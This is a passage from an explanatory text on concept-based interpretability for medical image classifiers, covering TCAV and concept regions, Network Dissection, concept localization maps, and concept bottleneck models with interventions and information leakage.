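
The vector *v* points in the direction in which nucleus area increases fastest, and the directional derivative works as before. Because a layer can have far more activations than there are images, the regression easily fits noise. Ridge regression limits this by choosing the *v* that minimises

‖*c*(*x*) − *v* · *f*ₗ(*x*)‖² + λ‖*v*‖²

over the probe images, where a larger λ forces the entries of *v* to be smaller. They also shorten the activations by keeping one value per channel, either its maximum or its average. In a late layer of their tumour network, taking the maximum raised *R*² for nucleus area from 0.46 to 0.60. *R*² is the share of the variation in the measurement that the regression accounts for, and they compute it on new images.

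The labelling work also changes, because a person or program must outline the nuclei before they can be measured. The probe dataset consisted of 300 patches of breast tissue from a collection in which annotators had outlined the nuclei by hand. The patches had no tumour labels and needed none, because the tumour network had learned from other images. Outlining every nucleus takes much longer than marking a concept as present or absent, but software can sometimes do it. In a second application, to an eye disease of premature babies, a program traced the blood vessels in about two thousand images and computed their curvature and width.

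Graziani and colleagues also replace the TCAV score with a bidirectional score, *R*² × μ/σ, where μ is the average of the derivatives and σ their standard deviation. They divide each score by the largest absolute score, so that all scores lie between −1 and 1. The table compares the two scores for breast tissue. The last three rows are measures of nuclear texture.

| Measurement | TCAV score | Bidirectional score |
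|---|---|---|
| Nucleus area | 0.34 | 0.10 |
| Contrast | 0.72 | 0.27 |
| Angular second moment (uniformity) | 0.05 | −0.53 |
| Correlation of neighbouring pixels | 0.01 | −1.00 |

The first row shows that ignoring the size of the derivatives can matter in practice. An increase in nucleus area raised the tumour output in only 34 percent of the images, which suggests that large nuclei are evidence against a tumour. But the bidirectional score is slightly positive, so the average derivative must be positive too, and the output must have changed more strongly in the minority of images where it rose. A pathologist expects larger nuclei in tumours, so would find the bidirectional score reassuring and the 34 percent score alarming.

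### Regions instead of directions

Both kinds of vector assume that a concept corresponds to a single direction. Crabbé and van der Schaar (2022), in *Concept Activation Regions*, argue that nothing in training makes a network arrange its activations this way, since it is trained to separate classes without using the concept labels. In their example, a network that distinguishes four animals places tigers near (1, 1), zebras near (−1, −1), lions near (1, −1) and cows near (−1, 1). A straight line can cut off any one of these corners, so the classes are easy to separate, but no straight line separates the two striped animals from the two plain ones. If tigers and zebras were on the positive side of a line *v* · *x* + *b* = 0, then *v* · (1, 1) + *b* and *v* · (−1, −1) + *b* would both be positive, and so would their sum, 2*b*. But having lions and cows on the negative side would, by the same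 addition, require 2*b* to be negative.

Their alternative is to look at which labelled examples lie nearby. A kernel κ measures how close two activation vectors are. A common choice is κ(*a*, *a*′) = exp(−γ‖*a* − *a*′‖²), which is 1 when the vectors are identical and approaches 0 as they move apart. The concept density at a point *a* is the average closeness to the examples with the concept minus the average closeness to those without it. It is positive near the tigers or zebras and negative near the lions or cows. In practice, a support vector classifier, which needs only some of the examples to draw its boundary, separates the region where the concept is present, called the concept activation region, from the region where it is absent. The TCAR score is the share of a class's images that fall inside the concept activation region.

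Crabbé and van der Schaar compared TCAR and TCAV scores with the true share of examples in each class that show the concept. The correlations for handwritten digits, heartbeat recordings and photographs of birds were 1.00, 0.99 and 0.86 for TCAR, and 0.60, 0.74 and 0.52 for TCAV. They conclude that TCAR more faithfully reflects how classes relate to concepts.

The comparison favours TCAR partly because of what it measures. TCAR does not use the derivative of the class score, so if 30 percent of melanoma images include a ruler and the network's activations register it, TCAR will be about 0.3 whether or not the ruler affects the diagnosis. TCAV concerns a concept's effect on the output, and there is no reason to expect that effect to match how common the concept is. Regions are therefore better for finding out whether a network has learned to recognise a sign, but they cannot show that the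 network relies on it.

The paper illustrates this use of regions with a network that predicted deaths from prostate cancer using a table of data on 171,942 men. Doctors grade these cancers from 1 to 5. The inputs did not include the grade, but they did include two scores from which it can be calculated. Classifiers fitted to the network's activations recognised each grade with 90 to 100 percent accuracy, and higher grades were associated with predicted death. A formula produced the grade labels, so experts did not have to assign them. The classifiers were linear, however, so the example does not show that curved boundaries were necessary.

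### How many labelled examples

| Study | What the labels record | Examples used |
|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | Arms and other concepts, for a network that recognises dumbbells | 30 images per concept |
| Nicolson and colleagues | Dermoscopic signs | 70 images per concept |
| Graziani and colleagues | Outlines of nuclei | 300 patches for all measurements |
| Crabbé and van der Schaar | Loops in digits, types of heartbeat, features of birds | 200 with and 200 without, per concept |
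| Crabbé and van der Schaar | Prostate cancer grades | 250 with and 250 without, per grade |

These are the numbers researchers used, and a concept may require more or fewer. Thirty pictures from a search engine were enough to find that arms mattered more than other concepts for recognising dumbbells, apparently because many training photographs showed someone holding one. Broden, a general collection of labelled images used in many studies, has about 50 examples per concept on average, according to Wenkmann and Garreau. SkinCon has fewer than that for most of its terms in the Fitzpatrick17k images. In dermoscopy, Nicolson and colleagues show that 70 images per sign can still produce poor vectors.

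### Where the vectors mislead

The choice of layer can change the result. Kim and colleagues found that classifiers for colours were accurate throughout a network, while those for people and objects improved in later layers, so an early layer may suit grey patterns better than irregular vessels. The very last layers are unsuitable because, if only a linear step separates a layer from the class score, the gradient is the same for every image and a vector's TCAV score is always 0 or 1.

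A concept's scores can conflict between layers even when the concept is easy to detect in several of them. Nicolson and colleagues measured how often a concept's scores in different layers fell on the same side of the random average. At least a quarter of the layers disagreed with the rest in 14 percent of cases for a standard image classifier, and in 23 percent for a network trained on artificial images of coloured shapes.

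They also prove that vectors from two layers can have the same effect on every image only under very restrictive conditions. For example, many networks replace negative activations with zero before passing them on. Raising an activation from 0.2 to 0.5 then adds 0.3 to the next layer, but raising it from −0.4 to −0.1 adds nothing, so no single shift in the next layer can match both. They recommend fitting vectors in several layers and treating disagreement as a reason not to draw a conclusion.

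Correlated concepts are harder to detect. In one version of the artificial images, only triangles could be red. The class "striped triangles" depended only on stripes and shape, and the network classified every striped triangle in the test set correctly. Red still received a high TCAV score because its vector had become similar to the one for triangles. If grey patterns and blue-whitish veils usually occur in the same lesions, a high score for one may reflect the network's response to the other.

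One remedy is to train the classifier to tell two related concepts apart. Kim and colleagues call the resulting vector a relative vector, and they used such vectors for the signs of retinopathy. A relative vector shows which of two signs the network responds to more, but training it requires images that show one sign without the other, and these may be rare.

The comparison images create a further problem, because the classifier uses any difference between them and the concept images. When Kim and colleagues fitted a vector to pictures of chief executives and used it to rank pictures of stripes, pinstripes came first, presumably because executives wear suits. Similarly, if the stripes in the probe images are always on the left, the vector represents "stripes on the left". This is one reason the vector for a concept can change from one probe dataset to another.

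Nicolson and colleagues encountered several of these problems at once in a melanoma classifier. They took labels for clinical signs from derm7pt and added their own for rulers, dark corners and dark borders. With random comparison images, the classifiers for clinical signs were only 50 to 65 percent accurate, probably in part because random dermoscopic images often contain the sign too. In the ISIC challenge data, for example, 59 percent of images show a pigment network. If the same share of comparison images showed the sign, even a perfect detector would agree with the labels only about 70 percent of the time.

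They then used comparison images that experts had labelled "absent" for the sign, so this approach also requires experts to annotate when a sign is missing. Accuracy rose to between 60 and 75 percent, still below the 80 to 90 percent for rulers and dark edges. But the vectors for opposite signs now resembled each other. The vector for regular vessels was more similar to the one for irregular vessels than to that of any other concept, probably because both separated images with visible vessels from images without them.

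For rulers, the classifiers were accurate but the TCAV scores contradicted each other. The scores at one layer suggested that rulers raised the melanoma score, and those at a later layer suggested that they lowered it, although the accuracies of the two classifiers differed by less than one percentage point. Nicolson and colleagues drew no conclusion about rulers, and they judged that neither set of vectors for the clinical signs could give meaningful scores. Yet the scores for the clinical signs had looked convincing, because they were high for atypical and irregular signs in melanomas, as a dermatologist would expect, and many of them agreed from layer to layer.

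## Showing where a concept lies, and why this takes segmentation masks

A concept activation vector can indicate that a network's melanoma score rises with streaks, but it doesn't show where in the image the network detects them. If the vector represents rulers instead, the evidence for "streaks" comes from the edge of the photograph, while the streaks are in the lesion. An analyst can notice this mismatch only if she knows where the streaks are, so someone has to mark them.

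Researchers can use such masks to name a part of the network, by searching a collection of them for the concept that matches that part best. They can also check whether the location an explanation gives for a concept agrees with the mask. Both uses require a measure of how well two regions overlap.

### Measuring the overlap

Suppose a dermatologist has marked 400 pixels as streaks. A map from the network highlights 500 pixels, and 300 of these lie inside her mask. Together the two regions cover 400 + 500 − 300 = 600 pixels.

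| Measure | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Intersection over union (IoU) | Overlap divided by the area the two regions cover together | 300 / 600 = 0.5 |
| Recall | Share of the mask that the map covers | 300 / 400 = 0.75 |
| Precision | Share of the map that lies inside the mask | 300 / 500 = 0.6 |

A useless map can have high recall. If the map highlighted all 50,176 pixels of a 224 by 224 image, recall would be 1, but the IoU would be only 0.008. IoU is a strict measure because it falls with every pixel of the concept that the map misses and every pixel outside the concept that it highlights. In the example, the IoU is only 0.5, although the map covers three quarters of the streaks.

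### Naming a unit

Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, used masks to name the individual units of image networks. A unit here is one channel of a layer, so for each image it produces a small grid of activations. The procedure for each unit has five steps:

1. Run every image in a collection with masks through the network and record the unit's activations.
2. Set a threshold *T* that only 0.5 percent of these activations exceed, counting all positions in all images.
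3. Enlarge each grid to the size of the masks by interpolation, and mark the pixels where the value is at least *T*.
4. Compare the marked region *M*(*x*) with the mask *L*(*x*) of each concept, adding up the pixels over the images *x*: IoU = Σ|*M*(*x*) ∩ *L*(*x*)| / Σ|*M*(*x*) ∪ *L*(*x*)|.
5. Name the unit after the concept with the highest IoU, provided that this is above 0.04.

The network needs no further training, and the procedure does not use gradients.

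Adding up the pixels before dividing penalises a unit that is right in only a few images. Suppose the overlap is 300 of 600 pixels in one image and 0 of 1,400 in another. The IoU is then 300 / 2,000 = 0.15, whereas averaging the two images' IoUs would give 0.25. The sums leave out images that have no labels in the concept's category. Otherwise, a unit's IoU would fall if it correctly marked a dog in an image where the annotators had labelled only textures.

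The masks came from Broden, the "Broadly and Densely Labeled Dataset", which Bau and colleagues assembled from five existing collections. It has 1,197 concepts. *A concept-aware explainability method for convolutional neural networks* (Gurkan, Arica and Yarman Vural, 2025) reports that it has more than 60,000 images.

| Category | Concepts | Average images per concept |
|---|---|---|
| Scene | 468 | 38 |
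| Object | 584 | 491 |
| Part | 234 | 854 |
| Material | 32 | 1,703 |
| Texture | 47 | 140 |
| Colour | 11 | 59,250 |

The rows add up to 1,376, presumably because some words appear in more than one category. Wenkmann and Garreau give an average of about 50 examples for Broden as a whole, but only scenes have that few.

To combine the collections, Bau and colleagues merged synonyms and dropped distinctions of position such as "left" and "front". A black pixel that one source labels "left front cat leg" has the labels "cat", "leg" and "black" in Broden. Software assigned the colour labels pixel by pixel. Scene and texture labels apply to whole images, so a match with one gives little information about where the concept lies in the image.

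The method can only assign names that are in its dataset, Broden, which contains everyday concepts. It might at best call a unit that responded to blue-whitish veils "blue". Naming units in a melanoma classifier would require masks of dermoscopic signs, and the ISIC challenge data include masks for only five signs.

### How far to trust the names

*Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) criticises the cut-off of 0.04 as surprisingly low and unexplained. Two regions of equal size would pass if they shared only 8 percent of their pixels. However, the threshold on activations keeps the IoU low even for a good unit. If a unit marks 0.5 percent of all pixels and the concept covers 5 percent, the IoU cannot exceed 0.1, even when every marked pixel lies on the concept. Pixels marked at random would give about 0.005, so a value of 0.04 is far better than chance, although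 the unit covers only a small part of the concept.

Bau and colleagues report that changing the cut-off affects how many units receive a name but not how networks rank. This supports using the method to compare networks, but it doesn't show that any particular name is right. They tested the names separately by asking online workers about units in a network trained to recognise scenes. For each unit, the workers saw 15 images, with the regions where the unit responded most strongly highlighted, and judged whether a word or phrase described most of them. The test included only units for which people had already found a valid description.

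In the last convolutional layer, this left 194 of 256 units. Workers accepted 71 percent of the automatic names, compared with 91 percent of descriptions written by people. In the first layer, the figures were 37 and 82 percent. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017), a longer version of the work, separates the results by type of concept. For texture units in the last layer, workers accepted 39 percent of the automatic names and 96 percent of the human ones. There were only 23 such units, but the gap is a concern for dermatology because a pigment network resembles a texture more than an object.

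Bau and colleagues also tested whether single units match nameable concepts better than random mixtures of units do. They replaced the 256 units of a layer with 256 random mixtures of them, using a rotation that later layers can exactly undo, so the network's classifications stay the same. The mixtures matched 80 percent fewer distinct concepts than the original units did. This is no argument against concept activation vectors, because an analyst fits those to a concept and does not choose them at random. Bau and colleagues also note that a concept often corresponds to several units together.

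Many concepts don't match any unit in a network. Gurkan and colleagues used Network Dissection to look for 200 object concepts from Broden in four networks. In each network, 395 to 484 of the 512 units received a concept's name, but only 24 to 29 of the concepts matched a unit, so many units must have shared a name. A dermatologist interested in streaks could easily find that no unit had that name.

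Gurkan and colleagues argue that the threshold discards most of a unit's activity. They instead average the unit's activation inside the mask without a threshold, which links at least 199 of the 200 concepts to units in every network. But they keep the 30 highest-ranking units for each concept, however weak the association, so nearly complete coverage is unsurprising. The average also ignores activity outside the mask, so a unit that is active everywhere can score highly for many concepts.

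Even a correct name doesn't show what the unit does. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* points out that Network Dissection does not test whether removing a unit affects how the network handles the concept.

### Mapping a concept in one image

A dermatologist usually wants to know where a particular sign is in her patient's image, regardless of which of the network's units represent it. Lucieri and colleagues create concept localization maps, starting with a concept activation vector for a sign such as streaks. The classifier that defines the vector gives each image a concept score, *v* · *f*ₗ(*x*) + *b*, which is high when the network's activations resemble those for images with streaks. The map shows which pixels influence this score, whereas an ordinary heat map does so for the melanoma score.

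The occlusion-based form covers a square of 30 by 30 pixels with black, runs the altered image through the network and records the new concept score. The square then moves by 10 pixels, and this repeats across the whole image. If the score for streaks is 1.5 on the original image and 0.2 when the square covers the lower left of the lesion, that area receives a high value of 1.3. An area receives zero if covering it leaves the score at 1.5. An image of 224 by 224 pixels has 20 positions in each direction, so one map takes 400 runs of the network.

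The gradient-based form needs far fewer runs. It keeps the tenth of the layer's activations with the largest absolute weights in *v* and discards the rest. It then computes how the remaining activations, *f*_C, change with each pixel. Because gradients are noisy, Lucieri and colleagues repeat this 15 times, each time adding different random noise *g*ⱼ to the image. One variant, SG-SQ, averages the squared gradients:

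*m* = (1/15) Σⱼ (∂*f*_C(*x* + *g*ⱼ) / ∂*x*)²

The other variant, VarGrad, takes the variance of the 15 gradients instead.

Neither form shows whether streaks raise the melanoma score, which still requires the directional derivative or a similar test.

### A test on artificial lesions

To measure how accurate the maps were, Lucieri and colleagues needed images with a mask for every concept. They generated the Simple Concept DataBase (SCDB), in which large geometric shapes on a black background stand for skin lesions. Smaller shapes inside them stand for the signs of disease. These vary in colour, position and orientation, and they are semi-transparent, so they can overlap as dermoscopic signs do. Combinations of shapes determine the class:

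| Class | Any one of these combinations |
|---|---|
| C1 | Hexagon and star; ellipse and star; triangle, ellipse and starmarker |
| C2 | Pentagon and tripod; star and tripod; rectangle, star and starmarker |

A star can belong to either class, so the network also has to use other shapes. Two other concepts, a cross and a line, are unrelated to the class, and random shapes outside the "lesion" serve as distractions. The dataset has 7,500 images for training and testing the classifier and another 6,000 for fitting the concepts.

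The masks are less exact than they could be, because each is the smallest circle that encloses the shape. An equilateral triangle fills only about 41 percent of its circle. A map that matched such a triangle exactly would have a precision of 1, but its recall and IoU would be 0.41.

Lucieri and colleagues tested the networks VGG16, ResNet50 and SE-ResNeXt-50. They kept the 2 percent of pixels with the highest values in each map and compared these with the mask in every validation image that contained the concept. The table gives the best average recall over the ten concepts.

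| Form of map | Recall |
|---|---|
| Occlusion | 68% |
| Gradient, SG-SQ | 38% |
| Gradient, VarGrad | 36% |

Since every map keeps the same share of pixels, no method gains recall by highlighting more of the image. A random 2 percent of pixels would have a recall of about 2 percent, so even the gradient maps contain information about location. But they often also highlighted other shapes, and for some concepts they failed in almost every example. One possible reason is that an activation with a large weight for "ellipse" also responds to hexagons. With occlusion, recall was above 80 percent for most of the concepts that determine the class.

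The best IoU, also from occlusion, was only 26 percent. If a recall of 68 percent and an IoU of 26 percent applied to a single mask of 400 pixels, the map would cover about 920 pixels, and only 272 of them would lie inside the mask. Such a map would show a dermatologist roughly where the sign is, but not its outline. The fixed 2 percent partly explains the low IoU. In an image of 224 by 224 pixels, 2 percent is about 1,000 pixels, so the IoU for a 400-pixel mask could not exceed 40 percent.

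The test may also favour occlusion. A black square on a black background removes a shape without adding anything very unusual, but on skin it would be a conspicuous new object that a network might treat as a dark structure. Lucieri and colleagues acknowledge that altering images in this way can distort the output and suggest filling the gap with realistic content instead.

### A contradiction in the results

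Lucieri and colleagues conclude that more complex networks represent concepts better. Their maps support this, since localisation improved from VGG16 to ResNet50 to SE-ResNeXt-50. The accuracy of the concept classifiers does not:

| | VGG16 | ResNet50 | SE-ResNeXt-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the two classes | 97.5% | 93.5% | 95.6% |
| Average concept accuracy | 85.7% | 81.1% | 72.8% |

Concept accuracy falls by almost 13 percentage points from the first network to the last, yet according to the accompanying text, these accuracies indicate "more informed representations of concepts" in complex architectures. The preprint and the authors' copy of the conference paper, which their research centre hosts, contain the same figures and sentence.

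Either the table or the sentence could be wrong. If the table is right, the network with the best maps was the worst at detecting whether a concept was present. This could happen because the location test used only images that contained the concept. A classifier that often predicts a star where there is none would be less accurate, but its recall in this test would not fall. Good localisation would then not guarantee that the concept is present, so a dermatologist would need figures for both localisation and detection.

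### Faces without masks

Lucieri and colleagues also applied the maps to CelebA, which contains 202,599 photographs of celebrities. Each photograph has image-level labels for 40 attributes, such as "bald" and "wearing lipstick", but no masks showing where the attributes appear. The researchers trained SE-ResNeXt-50 to classify the faces as male or female, which it did with 98.6 percent accuracy, and fitted vectors for the attributes. Without masks, they could not compute IoU or recall, so they inspected individual maps.

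Occlusion maps for "lipstick" correctly highlighted the lips, while gradient maps often included the cheeks as well. The maps for "sideburns", however, never marked sideburns and instead marked beards in general. Those for "goatee" and "mustache" rarely distinguished between the two. Testing against image-level labels had not revealed these problems, since accuracy was above 80 percent for all the facial-hair concepts. Many men with sideburns presumably also have beards, so a beard detector would match the "sideburns" label most of the time. Lucieri and colleagues suggest that the network learned only a general representation of facial hair, because telling the styles apart would not help it separate men from women.

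The occlusion maps for the concept "bald" were almost perfect, covering the forehead and the bald areas of the head. But the network often confused hats with baldness. A map over a hat is roughly where a map over a bald head would be, so location alone would not necessarily reveal this error. Here the image-level label shows that the concept is absent.

Inspecting the maps by eye works reasonably well for faces, because anyone can tell a beard from sideburns. But it doesn't show how often the maps are wrong, and a few striking examples may be unrepresentative. In dermoscopy, inspection also requires an expert, who is prone to confirmation bias.

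Image-level labels are enough to fit a concept, but measuring its location requires masks. A hospital could therefore use yes-or-no labels for the images that train the concept classifiers and have experts draw masks only on a smaller set for testing. *eXplainable Artificial Intelligence on Medical Images* (2023) describes ExAID, a system that applies concept localization maps to skin lesions. Its users can view the maps for a whole dataset at once, which makes systematic errors easier to spot. The datasets it uses record whether each sign is present, but their masks mark colours and the lesion's outline.

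### What an outline can test

An outline of the whole object can still reveal some errors. *Revealing Hidden Context Bias in Segmentation and Object Detection through Concept-specific Explanations* (Dreyer, Achtibat and colleagues, 2022) measures how much networks that locate objects in photographs rely on the surroundings. It treats each unit in a network as a concept and traces the unit's contribution to a detection back to the pixels. The unit's context score is the share of its positive contribution that lies outside the object's mask or bounding box, averaged over several images. If the positive contributions in one image add up to 10 and 3 of that lies outside, the score for that image is 0.3.

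In one network, units that responded to dogs contributed to the detection of frisbees. When the researchers edited the dog out of a photograph, the network no longer detected the frisbee. Switching off the dog units lowered the frisbee score by about 6 percent in images with a dog and made no significant difference in images without one. These tests matter because the context score only suggests a dependence. Its correlation with the measured effect of altering the background ranged from 0.55 to 0.80 across four networks.

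The same approach could help detect when a model relies on the ruler beside a melanoma. A concept whose contribution lay mostly outside the lesion's outline would be suspect even if nobody had labelled the rulers. But checking whether a map shows the streaks or a veil over them requires an annotator to draw a separate mask for each.

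## Networks trained to decide through concepts

Post hoc methods depend on what a network has learned, which may not include the signs a doctor looks for. A concept bottleneck model is instead trained to predict those signs, and it uses only those predictions to make a diagnosis. Earlier researchers had built such models for faces and animals, but ordinary deep networks soon became more accurate. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) showed in *Concept Bottleneck Models* how to turn almost any modern network into this kind of model.

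### A concept predictor and a label predictor

The concept predictor *g* turns an image *x* into one value for each concept in the vocabulary, ĉ = *g*(*x*). The label predictor *f* computes the output from these values alone, ŷ = *f*(ĉ). With the vocabulary of Chanda and colleagues, *f* would receive only 18 numbers about the lesion. To build *g*, developers can take an existing image network and resize one of its layers to have one unit per concept. The label predictor *f* can be a small network, a weighted sum or, as in the dermatology system that Chanda and colleagues showed to clinicians, a fixed rule.

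Each training example consists of an image *x*, its concept labels *c* and its class *y*. Koh and colleagues compared three ways of training:

- Independent training fits *g* to the concept labels and, separately, fits *f* to predict the class from the true concept labels. *f* receives the output of *g* only when the finished model is in use.
- Sequential training fits *g* first and then fits *f* to the predictions of *g*, so that *f* can adapt to the mistakes *g* tends to make.
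- Joint training fits both parts at once by minimising a combined loss.

The joint loss is

Σᵢ [ *L*_Y(*f*(*g*(*x*ᵢ)), *y*ᵢ) + λ Σⱼ *L*_C(*g*ⱼ(*x*ᵢ), *c*ᵢⱼ) ]

where *i* runs over the images and *j* over the concepts. *L*_Y measures the error in the class and *L*_C the error in one concept. For a yes-or-no concept, *L*_C is usually the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct answer. If a lesion has grey patterns, a prediction of 0.9 costs 0.11 and a prediction of 0.2 costs 1.61. The constant λ sets how much concept errors matter. A very large λ amounts to sequential training. As λ approaches zero, the model becomes an ordinary network, and a unit called "grey patterns" no longer has to respond to grey patterns.

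In this original form, every training image needs a label for every concept, because the loss contains a term for each pair of image and concept. A developer could skip the terms for missing labels, but independent training would still need a complete list of concept labels for each image to fit *f*. The 36,369 knee X-rays in the original experiments, with 10 concepts each, require about 364,000 labels. The 11,788 bird photographs, with 112 concepts each, require about 1.3 million, although a class-level table for the 200 species has only 22,400 entries.

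Nobody has to label concepts once the model is in use. To avoid expert labelling during training too, developers of many newer bottleneck models get the labels from vision-language models, which are trained on images and text. *Concepts Worth Having* (Debole, Passerini and colleagues, 2026) notes that these labels are less reliable than those from experts.

### Knee X-rays and birds

The knee X-rays came from the Osteoarthritis Initiative, a study of patients at risk of knee arthritis. The model predicted the severity of the disease on a scale from 0 to 3. Its concepts, such as bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space, are signs radiologists use to grade severity. The bird photographs came from CUB, which covers 200 species, and the concepts included wing colour and beak shape.

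The table compares the models with an ordinary network. For the knees, it gives the root mean square error (RMSE), roughly the typical size of an error on the scale. The ordinary network has no concept outputs, so its concept errors come from linear classifiers or regressions fitted to its activations afterwards.

| Model | Knee grade (RMSE) | Bird species (error) | Knee concepts (RMSE) | Bird concepts (error) |
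|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 24.0% | 0.529 | 3.4% |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 24.3% | 0.527 | 3.4% |
| Joint | 0.418 | 19.9% | 0.543 | 3.1% |
| Ordinary network | 0.441 | 17.5% | 0.680 | 9.3% |

Deciding through concepts did not reduce accuracy on the knee X-rays, probably because the ten signs contain most of what a radiologist needs to assign the grade. On the bird images, it lowered accuracy by 2.4 to 6.8 percentage points. A rise in error from 17.5 to 24 percent would matter in a clinic, although Koh and colleagues call the results comparable overall.

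The 3 percent concept error for birds is measured against class-level labels, set by majority vote within each species. Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues' *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (2026) finds that these match the labels for individual photographs in only about 82 percent of cases.

Concept labels can partly make up for a shortage of images. With a quarter of the knee data, the sequential model performed about as well as the ordinary network did with all of it. Each X-ray needs eleven labels instead of one, so the smaller dataset still requires 2.75 times as many labels in total. The extra labelling is worthwhile when new X-rays are hard to obtain and a radiologist has to look at each one anyway.

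Koh and colleagues also tested whether bottleneck models rely less on irrelevant features such as rulers. They pasted birds cut from photographs onto new backgrounds, so that each species appeared in one type of place in the training images and a different type in the test images. The ordinary network's error rose to 62.7 percent, while the bottleneck models had errors of 48 to 50 percent. Species with different backgrounds share concepts such as black wings, so the background is a poor clue to any one concept. A melanoma classifier would be less protected because it has only two classes. If rulers appear mostly beside melanomas, they also appear mostly beside irregular vessels, and the concept predictor can learn to treat a ruler as a sign of such vessels.

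### Correcting a concept

Suppose a melanoma model has two concepts, and its label predictor is a weighted sum:

melanoma score = 1.5 × (grey patterns) + 2.0 × (irregular vessels) − 1.8

A positive score means melanoma and a negative one means nevus. For one lesion, the concept predictor returns 0.2 for grey patterns and 0.9 for irregular vessels. The score is 0.3 + 1.8 − 1.8 = +0.3, so the model predicts melanoma. The dermatologist can see that the vessels contribute 1.8 points towards melanoma and the grey patterns only 0.3.

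She examines the lesion, finds no irregular vessels and sets that value to 0, which is called an intervention. The score becomes 0.3 + 0 − 1.8 = −1.5, and the recommendation changes to nevus. If she had agreed about the vessels and set the value to 1, the score would have risen to +0.5. With grey patterns at 0.2, the recommendation changes when the value for vessels crosses 0.75.

An intervention changes a concept's value inside the model, not the patient's condition, so the concept doesn't have to cause the disease for the correction to help. In an example from Koh and colleagues, knee swelling doesn't cause arthritis, but correcting a wrong value for swelling can still improve the predicted arthritis grade if the two usually occur together.

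Koh and colleagues simulated interventions by replacing predicted values with the recorded labels. On the knees, they corrected the concepts in a fixed order chosen on separate validation images. Correcting two of the ten concepts reduced the RMSE from over 0.4 to about 0.3. On the birds, they corrected related attributes together, such as all the possible wing colours. It took several of these group corrections to produce a large gain, partly because they chose the groups at random and many corrections were irrelevant to the bird.

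No radiologist took part in these simulations, which treated the recorded labels as correct. In practice, a dermatologist who overlooked faint vessels would change a correct value to a wrong one. Koh and colleagues call their bird results optimistic because they assumed that experts make no mistakes and that all birds of a species share the same attributes.

How a model was trained affected how much corrections helped. With all ten knee concepts corrected, the independent model was the most accurate, since its label predictor had learned from true concept labels. Without corrections, it was slightly less accurate than the others. A joint model with λ = 0.01 became slightly less accurate when the researchers replaced its concept values with the true ones, evidently because its own values no longer quite represented the concepts they were named after.

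### Leakage

Leakage occurs when concept scores carry information about the class beyond what the named concepts express. It arises easily when the scores are "soft", meaning they can take any value between 0 and 1. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) gives the example of a model that has to recognise men in photographs and encodes the name of a basketball team in its score for "young".

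*Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues, 2021) demonstrated leakage with handwritten digits. The task was to tell odd digits from even ones using only two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5". The researchers removed every 4 and 5 from the data, so neither concept applied to any image and the true concept labels were useless for the task. A label predictor should have been right 50 percent of the time, but it was right 69 percent of the time.

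They had used sequential training, so the concept predictor had learned nothing about odd and even numbers. The extra information came from differences in its scores. A concept score depends on how far an image lies from the boundary between "4" and "not 4", and this distance varies with the digit's shape. A 9, for instance, may look more like a 4 than a 0 does. The label predictor can use these differences even when all the scores are close to zero.

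An incomplete vocabulary makes leakage worse. In another experiment, Mahinpei and colleagues generated data with three independent yes-or-no properties, where the class depended on whether at least two were present. They gave a jointly trained model concepts for only two of the properties. The true labels for these two allow an AUC of 0.875, where AUC is the probability that a model ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. The model reached 0.999, so its two concept scores must have carried information about the third property.

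*Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) defines the amount of leakage as

*I*(*y*; ĉ | *c*) = *H*(*y* | *c*) − *H*(*y* | ĉ, *c*)

where *H* is the uncertainty about the class that remains when one knows the quantities after the bar. If the predicted scores ĉ tell us nothing about the diagnosis that the true labels *c* don't already tell us, leakage is zero. A simpler warning sign, which *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* develops into a measure, is that a classifier does better with the predicted concepts than with the true ones.

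Leakage can spoil a correction even when the user is right. Suppose the two-concept melanoma model never learned the concept "blue-whitish veil". Joint training still rewards it for giving lesions with a veil a high melanoma score, but it can raise the score only through its two concept values. It might therefore raise the value for irregular vessels from 0.1 to 0.4 whenever a veil is present. This doesn't affect concept accuracy, because any value below 0.5 counts as "absent".

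A melanoma with a veil, no irregular vessels and a value of 0.8 for grey patterns scores 1.2 + 0.8 − 1.8 = +0.2, which correctly indicates melanoma. The dermatologist confirms that there are no irregular vessels and sets their value to 0. The score falls to −0.6, so the model recommends nevus. Her observation was accurate, but the value she replaced contained the model's only information about the veil.

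Havasi and colleagues made this objection in 2022, as Espinosa Zarlenga (2026) recounts in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*. One remedy is to make the concepts "hard" by rounding every score to 0 or 1 before it reaches the label predictor. In the example, the vessels' 0.4 would become 0, and confirming their absence would change nothing. But rounding would already have discarded the evidence of the veil. Hard models are usually less accurate. Mahinpei and colleagues also found that even a modest number of meaningless hard concepts can carry more information about the data than one might expect.

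Havasi and colleagues also tried adding a side channel, a separate connection that passes extra information from the image to the label predictor. According to *Eliminating Information Leakage in Hard Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024), this improves accuracy but makes the model harder to interpret and correct.

### A defence of some leakage

Espinosa Zarlenga argues that vocabularies are almost always incomplete in practice. A model that uses nothing but the named concepts will then be inaccurate, and people will not use it. The better goal is "benign leakage", which leaves room for the missing information without interfering with corrections. It requires the model's representation of each concept to have two parts, one that a correction overwrites and a residual that it leaves alone. Two conditions must hold:

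- Sufficiency: *I*(*Y*; *R* | *C*) ≈ *I*(*Y*; *X* | *C*). The residuals *R* contain whatever the image *X* reveals about the class *Y* beyond the concepts *C*.
- Localisation: what a concept itself contributes to predicting the class lies in the part that a correction overwrites.

In the melanoma example, the evidence of the veil would have to be in a residual, where setting the vessels to 0 could not erase it.

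To encourage this, Espinosa Zarlenga adds a term to the loss that penalises errors in the predicted class after all the concepts have been set to their true values. This term directly promotes only sufficiency. Localisation is too hard to optimise directly, and the paper hypothesises that localisation follows because networks tend to learn the simplest solution available.

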